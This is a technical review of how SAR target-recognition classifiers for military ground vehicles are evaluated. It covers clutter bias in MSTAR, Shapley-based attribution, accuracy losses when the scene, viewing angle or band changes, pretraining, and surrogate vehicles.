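The flaw is now well known. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list it among the major faults of the data, and *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) calls learning from the background a common pitfall. Some researchers crop their patches more tightly to reduce it, but they don't agree on a size, so the amount of grass left in the picture varies from paper to paper. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf say this makes the scores hard to compare.

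Another way to avoid background bias is to collect the data differently. Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017) presented their own images in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, citing the good MSTAR scores with hidden targets as a sign of bias. Their images show scale models in a laboratory, with different backgrounds for training and testing. The network that scored 98.2 percent on MSTAR scored 92.5 percent on these images, even though it had only three target types to tell apart. The turrets also point in different directions in the training and test images, so the change of background is not the only thing that made this test harder.

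### Dividing the score between target, shadow and clutter

A score on clutter alone shows how much a classifier can learn from the ground, but not how much it uses the ground when the vehicle is there too. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the latter in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players.

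Here the players are the three regions of the image: target, shadow and clutter. The winnings are the number that the network assigns to the correct class, before it converts its numbers into probabilities. Li and colleagues show the network every combination of regions and fill the rest with a neutral pattern, called the baseline. An invented example gives these values:

| Visible regions | Network's score for the correct class |
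|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Clutter | 3 |
| Target | 5 |
| Shadow | 1 |
| Clutter and target | 9 |
| Clutter and shadow | 5 |
| Target and shadow | 7 |
| All three | 12 |

The regions can be revealed one at a time in six different orders, and the amount the clutter adds to the score depends on which regions are already visible. In two of the orders, the clutter comes first and adds 3. In another two, it comes second and adds 4, raising the score from 5 to 9 if it follows the target and from 1 to 5 if it follows the shadow. In the last two, it comes third and adds 5. The average over all six orders is 4, which is the clutter's Shapley value. The same calculation gives 6 for the target and 2 for the shadow. The three values add up to the full score of 12, so the clutter's share is a third.

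In general, for a set N of n regions and a score v(S) when the regions in S are visible, the Shapley value of region i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of regions that do not include i, and |S| is the number of regions in S.

Li and colleagues applied this to eight networks in the ten-class test. The clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 percent and exceeded the target's in half of the networks. The table gives these results and those of a follow-up experiment in which they evened out the clutter's brightness.

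| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clutter share | Test accuracy | Clutter share, evened out | Test accuracy, evened out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 35.9% | 95.7% | 6.6% | 90.3% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27.1% | 97.2% | 11.2% | 90.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31.0% | 92.8% | 24.2% | 77.6% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33.3% | 93.1% | 23.9% | 83.1% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34.2% | 95.8% | 22.5% | 90.8% |
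| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 39.4% | 95.8% | 36.9% | 86.5% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 37.8% | 98.0% | 36.3% | 93.3% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 27.8 | 49.7% | 98.2% | 45.3% | 95.2% |

The clutter's share is almost twice as large in ConvNeXtTiny as in AM-CNN, but their test accuracies are one percentage point apart, so test scores alone would not reveal the difference in clutter.

The shares divide up the network's internal score, so a share of 36 percent does not mean that 36 percent of the correct answers depend on the clutter. Some regions also add more to the score together than they do separately. In seven of the eight networks, this joint gain was largest for clutter and target, perhaps because a vehicle's brightness is easier to judge against the ground. The Shapley value splits joint gains between the regions involved, so part of the clutter's share is a contribution it makes only when the target is visible.

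### Brightness and texture

Li and colleagues suspected that a network can use the ratio of target brightness to clutter brightness. In the training images, the average target pixel is 2.9 times as bright as the average clutter pixel for the BTR70 and 6.9 times as bright for the ZSU-23-4. In the test images, the ratios are 3.0 and 7.4, and the ten target types rank in the same order as in training, apart from one tie.

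To test the idea, they rescaled the clutter so that the brightness ratio varied randomly between about 3.5 and 5, regardless of class. This removed the link between ratio and class but left the grass texture unchanged. The clutter's share fell from 36 to 7 percent in A-ConvNet, the smallest network, but hardly changed in the three largest. Li and colleagues conclude that the brightness ratio is one source of the background correlation, and that large networks can also memorise the texture.

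Every network's accuracy on the test images fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute this to the rescaling, which makes the clutter in the training images differ from that in the test images. This difference would not have affected a network that ignored clutter, so the drop is further evidence that these networks use it.

However, the ratio depends on the vehicle as well as the grass, because a type with many corners and flat plates sends back a stronger echo wherever it stands. Evening out the ratio therefore also removes some legitimate information about the vehicle. Some of what Li and colleagues count as clutter may also come from the vehicle. Their images came from the official conversion tool, which rescales brightness to a fixed range, so a very strong echo from the vehicle can make its surroundings look darker.

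This objection does not apply to Shaya's experiment, because Shaya adjusted each image's contrast using only the visible pixels, so that a hidden vehicle could not affect the brightness around it. The network's score of 73.3 percent must have come from the ground or from some other trace of how the images were collected.

### What blanking out a region does

All of these experiments remove part of an image, and the result depends heavily on how they do it. Belloni and colleagues trained a network on whole images, then blacked out regions of the test images. According to figures Shaya quotes, accuracy fell from 98 percent to 33 percent when they removed the clutter, and to 27 percent when they removed the target. Shaya trained new networks on images in which everything outside a central square of 64 pixels was black, and these networks scored 98.5 percent.

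Removing the clutter lowered performance by 65 points in one experiment and by less than one in the other. The network that Belloni and colleagues tested had never been trained on images of vehicles surrounded by black, so nobody can tell how much of its collapse came from the missing grass and how much from the unfamiliar images. Retraining removes the unfamiliarity, but it tests something different, which is what a network could learn from a region alone.

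The shape of the hole left by removing the target matters as well, because a network might work out the vehicle type from it. Li and colleagues and Belloni and colleagues used outlines that other researchers had computed from 3D models of the vehicles. These do not always match the radar image, so parts of a vehicle can end up in the clutter. Shaya avoided target-shaped holes by using squares of the same size for every image. But a square of 64 pixels covers much more than a vehicle about 23 resolution cells long, so the "target only" images include grass and shadow, and the 98.5 percent does not prove that the vehicle alone is enough. Heiligers and Huizing cut closer to the vehicle with segmentation masks and got 97.2 percent from the target alone. That is better evidence, although their masks may have revealed the outline.

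Shapley values also depend on the baseline, which is what replaces a region when it is removed from the image. A radar shadow is already nearly black, so replacing it with black would change little and make the shadow look unimportant. Li and colleagues therefore filled the missing regions with weak random noise that does not resemble target, shadow or clutter. A different filling would have given different shares, so the exact percentages are best treated as rough. The finding that clutter contributes substantially does not depend on them, because it also appears in experiments without Shapley values.

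### Does it matter on other ground?

A network that uses the clutter may also have learned to recognize the vehicle, in which case it could still do well on other terrain without the familiar background. The MSTAR test cannot show whether it would, because the test includes no other terrain.

Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, argues that the data are good for developing and debugging a classifier but poor for showing that it will perform well in use, because the targets are centred, the patch size is fixed, the clutter is sparse and each picture contains a single object. A network trained for the paper scored 93 percent on seven MSTAR classes, and in images from a narrow range of viewing angles the classes formed tight, separate clusters inside the network. This supports the claim that the task is easy, at least when vehicles are seen from one side.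 The paper describes the backgrounds as relatively homogeneous. They look that way, but the description understates the problem, since the grass differs enough between classes for a network to tell the classes apart.

Milligan also reports that the same network scored only 41 percent on ATRNet-STAR, but that figure cannot be used because it does not appear to come from that data set. Milligan attributes the data set to AFRL and lists results for the T72, the BMP2 and other military types, whereas ATRNet-STAR comes from China's National University of Defense Technology and contains 40 types of civilian vehicle. The results also cover ten classes, although the network's MSTAR results cover seven.

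Better evidence comes from experiments that change the ground and keep the vehicle. In *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023) cut the vehicles and their shadows out of the MSTAR images and placed them on other clutter from the same programme, such as roads, car parks and the edges of streams. They used separate backgrounds for training and testing. Shaya reports that accuracy dropped to between 50 and 60 percent when they exchanged the clutter in the test images. A pasted vehicle differs slightly from one imaged on the new ground, because its echo still includes reflections from the old ground and the join may be visible. Even so, such a large drop would be hard to explain if the network had relied mainly on the vehicle.

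Shaya tested the question on real ground with ATRNet-STAR. This dataset was recorded in five scenes, partly to avoid MSTAR's reliance on a single grass field, but variety alone did not remove the problem. On the standard split, which mixes all the scenes in training and testing, a network given only the surroundings identified the hidden vehicle 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing among the 40 types. The vehicles are not always centred, so Shaya also checked whether their position in the patch gave them away. Position explained very little of the result, since a network given only the location of the blanked square scored 5.2 percent.

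What the network learns from the surroundings does not carry over to new scenes. A network trained on the surroundings in the two open scenes was right 75.6 percent of the time on held-out images from those scenes, but 6.9 percent of the time in the three cluttered ones. Learning from the surroundings also lowered accuracy in the cluttered scenes. Accuracy there rose from the 22.8 percent reported earlier for whole images to 30.8 percent when Shaya trained and tested on only a square around the vehicle.

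A gain of eight points confirms that the background causes some of the network's errors, but it is small next to the total loss. With only the square visible, accuracy still fell from 94.7 percent in the training scenes to 30.8 percent in the new ones, so most of the failure must have other causes. Background left inside the square may account for some of it. The square measures 80 × 80 pixels and the median box around a vehicle 45 × 45, so about two thirds of the "target only" picture is usually surroundings. But trees and buildings also change the vehicle's own image when they hide parts of it or add their echoes to it, and removing all background correlation would not solve that problem.

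More radar data in training does not necessarily help either. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, the network from the earlier comparison whose developers had pretrained it on about 180,000 radar images. On the standard MSTAR test it scored 99.1 percent, the same as the network pretrained on photographs. With the vehicle hidden, it scored 79.2 percent, while the other network scored 73.3 percent. Shaya suspects that the pretraining taught SARATR-X to model terrain well, but has not tested this.

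## What happens when one condition changes

Cropping away most of the background raised the accuracy of Shaya's network in unfamiliar scenes only from 23 to 31 percent, so most of its errors there had other causes. To find out which changes lower accuracy, testers train and test a classifier under one set of conditions, then change a single condition, hold the rest as steady as the data allow, and test it again. The drop in accuracy is an estimate of that change's effect.

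This kind of test goes back to the MSTAR programme and its extended operating conditions. The programme was developing software that predicts how a suspected vehicle would appear to the radar in a given situation and compares the prediction with the image. Keydel and colleagues saw the software's ability to handle many targets and situations without new training as a key advantage. They argued that software that relies on recorded examples can handle only the situations in its reference collection. Today's neural networks learn from recorded examples, so the warning applies to them. The programme also invested heavily in regular independent evaluations, and *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (1999) describes how the evaluators selected their test conditions.

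The public MSTAR images allow only limited tests of this kind. Only three vehicle types, the 2S1, the BRDM2 and the ZSU-23-4, have test images at depression angles of 30 and 45 degrees, with fewer than 900 images at each angle. To test other conditions, researchers often alter the standard images by computer. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list added noise, coarser resolution and artificial concealment of 10 to 50 percent. Liu and colleagues object that studies usually simulate concealment by blanking out part of the image, which does not look like real concealment in radar data.

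### Five changes, ten classifiers

ATRNet-STAR allows a much fuller test because it covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Liu and colleagues trained ten classifiers on it and tested each under matched conditions and after five changes. In the table, X and Ku are the two radar bands. HH means the radar sends and receives horizontally polarised waves, and the polarisation test uses the three other combinations of horizontal and vertical.

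| Condition changed | Training | Test | Training images | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All conditions | All conditions | 68,091 | 76.4% | 96.4% | SARATR-X |
| Scene | Sandstone, bare soil | Urban, factory, woodland | 19,584 | 12.9% | 33.6% | HDANet |
| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45°, 60° | 24,361 | 21.8% | 43.1% | ConvNeXt |
| Azimuth angle | 0–60° | 60–360° | 18,636 | 14.9% | 29.0% | ViT |
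| Band | X | Ku | 27,711 | 60.9% | 89.2% | SARATR-X |
| Polarisation | HH | The other three | 24,361 | 49.0% | 84.6% | SARATR-X |

Guessing among 40 types would be right 2.5 percent of the time, so the classifiers beat chance even in the hardest tests. But the best of them is wrong about two times in three in new scenes, and more often than that when it sees targets from new sides. Every classifier does worse after a change of scene or angle than after a change of band or polarisation. The best result after a change of scene or angle is 43.1 percent, which is below the worst result after a change of band or polarisation, 49.0 percent.

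The ranking of the classifiers changes with the condition. ViT, a transformer network designed for photographs, came last under matched conditions and first on unseen azimuth angles. HDANet, which learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings as well as to classify it, was fifth under matched conditions and first in new scenes. SARATR-X was first under matched conditions but was right only 19.5 percent of the time in new scenes.

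Systems that must also find the vehicle in the image show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues tested six, and the best mAP50 was 95.5 percent when training and test conditions matched, 87.5 percent when the band changed, 37.2 percent in new scenes, 33.5 percent at steeper depression angles and 28.7 percent on unseen azimuths.

### Why angle and scene matter more than band

The two bands in *SAR-GTR* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) have frequencies of 9.6 and 14.6 gigahertz, which correspond to wavelengths of about 3.1 and 2.1 centimetres. Both wavelengths are much shorter than a vehicle, so largely the same corners and plates produce the bright points, in the same places. The points' relative strength changes, but their layout stays recognisable. Changing the polarisation has a similar effect; Xiong and colleagues find that it mainly alters texture and brightness.

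Changing the depression angle changes the layout of the image. The radar places every echo by its distance, and a roof is closer to the aircraft than the ground directly below it, so the roof appears shifted towards the radar. On an image projected onto the ground, the shift is the height multiplied by the tangent of the depression angle. For a roof two metres up, the shift is about half a metre at 15 degrees, two metres at 45 degrees and three and a half metres at 60 degrees. As the angle increases, the shadow gets shorter, and Xiong and colleagues observe that the number of bright points changes too. ConvNeXt, trained at 15 degrees, was right 63.2 percent of the time at 30 degrees, 45.1 percent at 45 degrees and 21.3 percent at 60 degrees.

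The same difference in angle between training and test data can reduce accuracy by very different amounts. When Shaya trained networks at 30 degrees and tested them at 45, or the reverse, accuracy was 71 to 72 percent. When the networks were trained at 45 degrees and tested at 60, it was 41.6 percent. Shaya suggests, without having tested it, that the shadow, the shift of raised parts and the strongest reflections all change fastest at steep angles. That cannot be right for the shadow. For a vehicle two metres high, the shadow shortens by four metres between 15 and 30 degrees, but by less than one metre between 45 and 60. The shift of raised parts does grow fastest at steep angles, so it is the more likely cause.

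A change of azimuth brings different sides of the vehicle into view. A flat side panel returns a strong echo only when the radar faces it almost squarely, so bright points can appear or vanish within a few degrees. The results by sector suggest that the vehicle's symmetry helps recognition. The training views cover 0 to 60 degrees, and the sector from 300 to 360 degrees shows roughly their mirror image if zero is the front or rear of the vehicle. All ten classifiers did best in that sector. SARATR-X scored 46.7 percent there and 12.3 percent between 240 and 300 degrees. It scored 28.9 percent between 60 and 120 degrees, although that sector is just as close to the training views as the one from 300 to 360 degrees.

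In a new scene, trees and buildings interfere with the vehicle's echo. In woodland, Xiong and colleagues found echoes from trees mixed into the same resolution cells as the vehicle. Seven of the ten classifiers scored below 7 percent there. HDANet reached 27.6 percent, which fits the idea that learning the vehicle's boundary helps.

Two of the ten classifiers use the full radar signal, including its phase. They scored 26.1 and 29.7 percent in new scenes, better than most, but only 63.7 and 60.9 percent after the change of band, where most of the others scored above 75. Liu and colleagues explain that phase is more sensitive to changes in angle and sensor. Information that helps a classifier tell a vehicle from a tree can therefore lower its score on a different radar.

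These figures are for radar. According to Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf's comparison of sensors, recognition from ordinary, infrared or radar images requires stored views of the target from several sides, so a new viewing angle is a problem for all three. The loss may well be smaller for cameras, because a photograph usually changes gradually as the camera moves round a vehicle. An infrared image also depends on how recently the vehicle's engine ran, so an equivalent infrared test would use training images from one season or time of day and test images from another.

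### Other explanations for the losses

The tests that change one condition use far fewer training images than the matched test, which may lower their scores, since accuracy usually rises with the amount of data. The scene test, for example, has 19,584 training images, compared with 68,091 for the matched test. But the best score on the band test is 89.2 percent, with only 27,711 training images.

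Another test by Liu and colleagues is an even closer comparison. It combines the 40 civilian types with the ten from MSTAR under matched conditions, with only 18,071 training images. If the MSTAR part is the usual 3,671 images, each civilian type has 360, slightly fewer than the 384 or more in the scene test. SARATR-X still scored 85.2 percent. Even if all its mistakes were on the civilian types, it would have recognised about 82 percent of those images, more than four times its rate in new scenes.

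For depression angles, Shaya kept the training sets the same size by giving every network 230 images of each type, whatever the training angles. Accuracy still fell as the test angle moved further from the nearest training angle, from an average of 57 percent at a gap of 15 degrees to 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45.

More images from the same angle seem to help mainly at nearby angles. Shaya's ConvNeXt network had 8,280 training images at 15 degrees, and Liu and colleagues' network had 24,361. The network with more images did about nine percentage points better at 30 degrees and four points better at 45 degrees, but one point worse at 60 degrees. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their networks differently and did not use identical test images.

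Shaya also found no benefit from spreading a fixed number of images over more angles. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0 percent when tested at 45 degrees. When half of its training images came from 15 degrees instead, the score fell to 63.9 percent, because fewer images were left at 30 degrees, the angle that mattered most. More angles might help if the total number of images were much larger.

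The matched score of 96.4 percent, on the other hand, is probably too high. The drone's antennas recorded each view in four polarisations and, outside the urban scene, also in two bands. If a random split puts 70 percent of the images into training, more than 97 percent of test images will have another image of the same view in the training set. Part of the difference between 96.4 and 33.6 percent is therefore due to an unusually easy matched test. The size of that part is unknown, but an easy matched test does not explain why the scores in new scenes are so low.

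Siblings also make the band and polarisation results better than they would be in the field. The polarisation test has almost exactly three test images for every training image, so nearly every vehicle in the test also appears in the training set, on the same ground and from the same angle. Anything the network has learned about that ground may still help. The band test is similar. Its accuracy of 89.2 percent was measured with only the band changed, whereas a new radar over a new country would also bring new ground and new angles.

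In the scene test, bare soil and woodland contain only 11 of the 40 types, so some types have twice as many training images as others, and a network may learn to associate bare soil with those 11. Woodland has little effect on the overall score because it supplies only 5 percent of the test images. The urban images show the vehicles at azimuth steps of 5 degrees, whereas the training images use steps of 30, so the test also changes the azimuth angle a little. This does not seem to matter much, since HDANet scored 33.7 percent on the urban images and 34.3 percent on the factory images, which have the same 30-degree steps as the training images.

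### When only some vehicles are missing

In all of these tests, the change affects every type equally. An army is more likely to have an uneven collection, with its own vehicles recorded from every angle and an opponent's from only a few. Shaya simulated this by providing training images at two depression angles for 30 of the 40 types and at only one of those angles for the other ten, then testing at the angle missing for the ten. Shaya repeated the experiment until each type had been among the ten.

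| Training angle of the ten types → test angle | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten types when the other 30 have them | Accuracy on the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

Adding images of the other vehicles made recognition of the ten worse. At 60 degrees, the network assigned 89.5 percent of images of the ten to one of the 30 better-covered types, compared with 75 percent for random guessing. Shaya attributes this to the network learning to associate the look of steep-angle images with the types it has seen at that angle.

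The overall accuracy at 60 degrees would be about 54 percent, but that average doesn't show that the network hardly ever recognises a quarter of the types. Because the network must choose among 40 names, it cannot answer "unknown" and reports the missing vehicle as a different, familiar one. As a precaution, Shaya proposes having software check how far the image's depression angle is from the nearest training angle for each candidate type and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large.

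### Whether pretraining helps

One response is that the networks were trained on too little data. On this view, a network first trained on a very large and varied dataset, most of it unlabelled, should need only a few examples of the target and should perform better in new conditions.

Liu and colleagues tested SARATR-X alongside HiViT, a network of the same design without pretraining on radar images, so the comparison is a fair test of that pretraining. Pretraining raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points under matched conditions and by 18.5 points after the change of band. It helped least in the two tests with the lowest scores, adding 3.7 points in new scenes and 3.6 points on unseen azimuths.

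In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, Inkawhich (2025) compared 16 pretrained networks at the Air Force Research Laboratory. In one experiment, Inkawhich used each network without further training and gave every test image the label of the most similar training image. The table compares the scores of three of these networks with the highest scores of the ten classifiers and with those of SAR-GTR, Xiong and colleagues' method, which describes a vehicle by the physical properties and arrangement of its bright points.

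| Method | Matched | New scenes | Steeper depression | New azimuths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores of the ten classifiers | 96.4% | 33.6% | 43.1% | 29.0% |
| SAR-GTR | 93.3% | 31.8% | 37.8% | 27.1% |
| DINOv3, pretrained on web photographs | 44.0% | 6.3% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| DINOv2, further trained on other radar images | 84.1% | 20.8% | 26.8% | 31.1% |
| The same, plus unlabelled ATRNet-STAR images | 96.7% | 45.2% | 57.8% | 59.7% |

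SAR-GTR does not beat the best network in any column, but the best network varies between columns, and none of these leaders comes close to the top in all three difficult tests. Building in some physics seems to make performance more even across these tests, though it is still far too low for use.

A larger network does not make up for a lack of relevant training images. The DINOv3 network in the table has 6.7 billion parameters, almost 80 times as many as the DINOv2 network. Yet the smaller network did much better after further training on about 110,000 radar images from other collections, and it outperformed the best of the ten classifiers on new azimuths.

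The last row has by far the best results, but its network was pretrained on about 70 percent of the images in the scene test, without their labels. This happened because Inkawhich added the matched test's training images to the pretraining, and those are a random 70 percent of the whole collection. The network had therefore already learned what vehicles in the urban scene look like. It scored 45.2 percent in new scenes with the added images in its pretraining and 20.8 percent without them.

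*SARATR-X-v2* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to SARATR-X and reports leading results on twelve radar benchmarks. If the pretraining of such networks included images from ATRNet-STAR, high scores on that collection's changed conditions are not evidence of how the networks perform in unfamiliar conditions.

Learning from unlabelled images of the target area is plausible in itself, because an army can often fly a radar over a region before anyone has identified the vehicles in it. Inkawhich's results suggest that such flights could be very valuable. But the unlabelled images in this experiment showed the same 40 vehicle types as the test, each cropped to a single vehicle. Images from a real front would show mostly empty ground and civilian traffic, with few target vehicles. A more realistic experiment would pretrain on unlabelled images from one town and test in another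 part of the same region, with vehicles that the pretraining images do not show.

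## Stand-in vehicles and differences within a type

The tests on ATRNet-STAR changed the scene, the viewing angle or the radar, but the training and test images showed the same 40 civilian vehicle types. An army preparing for an opponent's tanks usually has to train on the vehicles it can get, so the vehicles also change between training and battle. A replica or a related vehicle differs from the target in many details, and even a genuine T-72 differs from other T-72s in its equipment, repairs and dents.

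### What each stand-in preserves

Test ranges use many kinds of stand-in vehicle. According to Henderson's *Right on target*, the workshop at Yuma Proving Ground, a US Army test site, builds everything from silhouettes to detailed vehicles that move. The table compares the main kinds in general terms.

| Stand-in | Optical image | Infrared image | Radar image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related vehicle, such as another country's tank | Similar size and layout, different details | Real engine heat, perhaps in a different place | Strong echoes from real armour, in a different pattern |
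| Export version or captured example | Right shape, perhaps different equipment and wear | Right heat pattern if it still runs | Right pattern except where armour or equipment differs |
| Full-size replica | Right outline and paint | Heat only where the builders add it | Depends on added reflectors |
| Vehicle with a false hull or turret | Right outline from a distance | Heat of the vehicle underneath | Mixture of the vehicle underneath and the added parts |
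| Scale model in a laboratory | Right shape, artificial surroundings | No realistic heat | Close if the builders also scale the frequency and materials |
| Museum or parade vehicle | Right shape, but clean and without field equipment | Cold in a museum, warm in a parade | Right hull, wrong load and surroundings |
| Civilian vehicle | Wrong shape | Real engine heat, but no armour | Usually weaker echoes, no turret or gun |

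A vehicle's radar signature is especially hard to imitate because some of the metal corners that produce the strongest echoes are small or half hidden. Raynal, Bickel and colleagues (2011), in *Radar Cross Section Statistics of Ground Vehicles at Ku-band*, examined 28 radar images of four derelict M-47 tanks at a US air base. In most of the images a single bright point dominated, possibly produced by the corner between the turret and the top of the hull. If so, a replica with the right outline but no metal corner there would lack that bright point.

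*Low-Cost, High Fidelity Ground Vehicle Targets for Test & Evaluation* (Sanders, Finley and Hoffman, 2018) describes full-size corrugated-plastic copies of the T-72, BMP-2 and BTR-80. The builders can add a heat kit and parts that make the copies reflect radar more strongly, since plastic doesn't reproduce a tank's heat or radar reflection. They validated the three designs in visible light, infrared and radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar. Matching the cross-section is easier than matching a radar image, because two objects can reflect equally strongly overall but have bright points in different places, and a radar-image classifier depends on where those points are. Sanders and colleagues don't report whether recognition software gives the same answers for the replicas as for the real vehicles.

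Much open research uses civilian vehicles in place of military ones. Raynal and colleagues measured the strongest point in each image and found that the median was about 20 times higher for large vehicles, which included tanks, launchers and school buses, than for five passenger vehicles. This factor is rough because the polarisation differed between the two groups. A tank may still stand out from clutter better than a van does, so the low scores in ATRNet-STAR's cluttered scenes may understate how well tanks would be recognised. They could also overstate it, since cars have no turrets that turn and rarely carry nets or fuel drums.

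Parks and museums display real military vehicles. Liu and colleagues list a Chinese collection, NUAAminiSAR, with radar images of eight military vehicles and an aircraft in a national defence park. If each exhibit stays in the same place, software can learn to recognise the ground instead of the vehicle, as it does in MSTAR. Parade photographs have a similar problem. The vehicles are freshly painted and lined up in neat rows on tarmac, so a test on these pictures includes no mud, branches or stowed equipment.

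### Scale models and their originals

Radar echoes depend on an object's size in wavelengths, so a 1/16-scale model viewed at 16 times the radar's frequency should produce the same pattern of echoes as the full-size vehicle. This works well for metal, but rubber, plastic and soil respond differently at different frequencies. Model builders therefore need substitute materials that behave at the higher frequency as the originals do at the lower one.

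*A comparison of fully polarimetric X-band ISAR imagery* (Goyette, Dickinson and colleagues, 2006) compared a 1/35-scale model of a T-72 with a larger model and a full-size tank, using one image for every degree of azimuth. The small model's images had a correlation of about 93 percent with those of the full-size tank, but only 82 percent with those of models of two other vehicles, the T-80 tank and the 2S6 air defence vehicle. The average pixel difference was about 6 percent for the full-size T-72 and 10 percent for the other vehicles.

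By these measures the model is a good substitute, but the wrong vehicles in the comparison were also scale models. An army would compare images of real vehicles with the model, so it also needs to know whether the model resembles the right real tank more than it resembles other real tanks.

Giles, Kersey and colleagues made that comparison at a higher radar frequency in *A Study of Target Variability and Exact Signature Reproduction Requirements* (2001). A team of six spent three days measuring two T-72s, recording the external fittings to within two millimetres, and model makers built 1/16-scale replicas from the measurements. One tank was a T-72M1, an export version, and the other was a T-72BK, a command version of the Soviet army's T-72B. The study also included "generic" models, which represent a type without copying a particular vehicle. The table gives the average pixel difference,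 so a lower figure means the images are more alike.

| Images compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Full-size T-72M1, measured twice | 7.2% |
| Full-size T-72M1 and full-size T-72BK | 9.2–9.4% |
| Full-size T-72M1 and full-size M-60 (US tank) | 10.0–10.5% |
| Replica of the T-72M1 and its original | 10.1–10.4% |
| Replica of the T-72BK and its original | 10.6% |
| Replica of the T-72BK and the full-size T-72M1 | 10.4–10.6% |
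| Generic T-72M1 model and the full-size T-72M1 | 10.7–11.0% |
| Generic T-80UD model and the full-size T-72M1 | 10.6–10.7% |

The replica of the T-72M1 was closer to its original than to any other full-size tank, and Giles and colleagues consider the overall agreement good. But the replica of the T-72BK was no closer to its original than to the T-72M1, which has the same hull and a different turret. The generic models did worse, as the model of a T-80UD resembled the real T-72M1 at least as much as the generic model of a T-72M1 did. An army that knows a tank only from photographs can build only a generic model, and it could not use this measure to tell the two types apart.

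The results for the full-size tanks matter to anyone who relies on export versions as stand-ins. Measured by pixel difference, the T-72M1 differed from the T-72BK almost as much as it differed from an American M-60. Pixel difference is a crude measure, though, and a trained classifier may separate these tanks much better.

### Other vehicles of the same type

*New SAR target recognition based on YOLO and very deep multi-canonical correlation* (2021) describes a separate MSTAR release that adds eight T-72s to the three in the standard test. But the standard test uses the same vehicles as the training set, so the software never has to recognise an individual vehicle it hasn't seen.

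In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) trained a network on the usual ten types but kept only one BMP2 and one T72 in the training set. They then measured how often it recognised each of the three BMP2s and three T72s, averaging over 100 training runs. Within each type, the vehicles differ in equipment, such as side skirts, the plates that hang over the tracks.

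| Vehicle in training | Accuracy on the same vehicle | Accuracy on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| T72 no. 132 | 93.1% | 64.8% (812), 65.0% (s7) |
| T72 no. 812 | 96.1% | 72.0% (132), 72.4% (s7) |
| T72 no. s7 | 91.0% | 70.9% (132), 84.3% (812) |
| BMP2 no. 9563 | 77.5% | 60.1% (9566), 60.4% (c21) |
| BMP2 no. 9566 | 83.4% | 72.8% (9563), 60.5% (c21) |
| BMP2 no. c21 | 80.5% | 81.9% (9563), 69.8% (9566) |

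Average accuracy fell from 93 to 72 percent for the T72 and from 80 to 68 percent for the BMP2. The radar, depression angle and amount of training data were the same for familiar and new vehicles, but the ground may have differed. If the vehicles stood on different patches of grass, a network that had learned the grass would also do worse on a new vehicle. Camus and colleagues did not separate the effect of the ground from that of differences between the vehicles, and they caution that their experiment covers only two types.

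The loss depends heavily on which vehicles are compared. The network trained on BMP2 no. c21 did slightly better on no. 9563 than on c21, while the one trained on T72 no. 132 lost 28 percentage points on each of the other two T72s. A developer with only c21 and 9563 could have concluded that differences within a type do not matter.

With one vehicle, a developer cannot even begin to estimate these differences. The usual estimate of variance is

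s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)

where xᵢ is the accuracy on vehicle i, x̄ the average and n the number of vehicles. For n = 1 this is zero divided by zero. Three vehicles give an answer, but a very uncertain one. If accuracies follow a bell-shaped distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one, at 95 percent confidence. With 11 vehicles the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. Both figures assume that the vehicles are a random sample of their type, whereas a test range has whichever ones its government managed to obtain.

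A single vehicle also limits what a network can learn. If the only T-72 in the training set has a toolbox on its left side, the toolbox is as reliable a sign of a T-72 there as the turret. Relying on the toolbox would cause training errors if the set included a second T-72 without one, but with only one tank, neither training nor the standard test reveals the mistake.

Many studies that do test on new vehicles also test on vehicles from the training set, which can raise the overall score. In the most common version of the test, according to Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, researchers train on one BMP2, one T72, the BTR60 and the T62, then test on the other BMP2s and T72s and the same BTR60 and T62. If they use all the images taken at 15 degrees, 468 of the 1,246 test images show a vehicle from the training set. Software that recognised 70 percent of the new vehicles and 98 percent of the familiar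 ones would score 80.5 percent. *Crucial Feature Capture and Discrimination for Limited Training Data SAR ATR* (2023) uses a stricter test set of two BMP2s and five T72s, none of which appear in training.

Vehicles of one type can look more alike by simple measures of the radar echo than they do to a classifier. Raynal and colleagues cite an earlier study of 11 full-size T-72s, in which different configurations changed the strength of the echo by no more than 3 decibels, a factor of two. A difference that small should matter little to a radar that only has to detect a tank, but a classifier also uses the arrangement of the bright points, so it might still fail to recognise some of the 11.

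### Validating a surrogate

US test organisations have a formal procedure for deciding whether a stand-in is good enough. Under the U.S. Navy's *Validation of Navy Threat Simulators, Targets and Digital Threat Models and Simulations* (2017), the developer verifies that the stand-in meets its design, a part of the Department of Defense validates it against what is known of the real threat, and the operational test agency then accredits it for a particular use.

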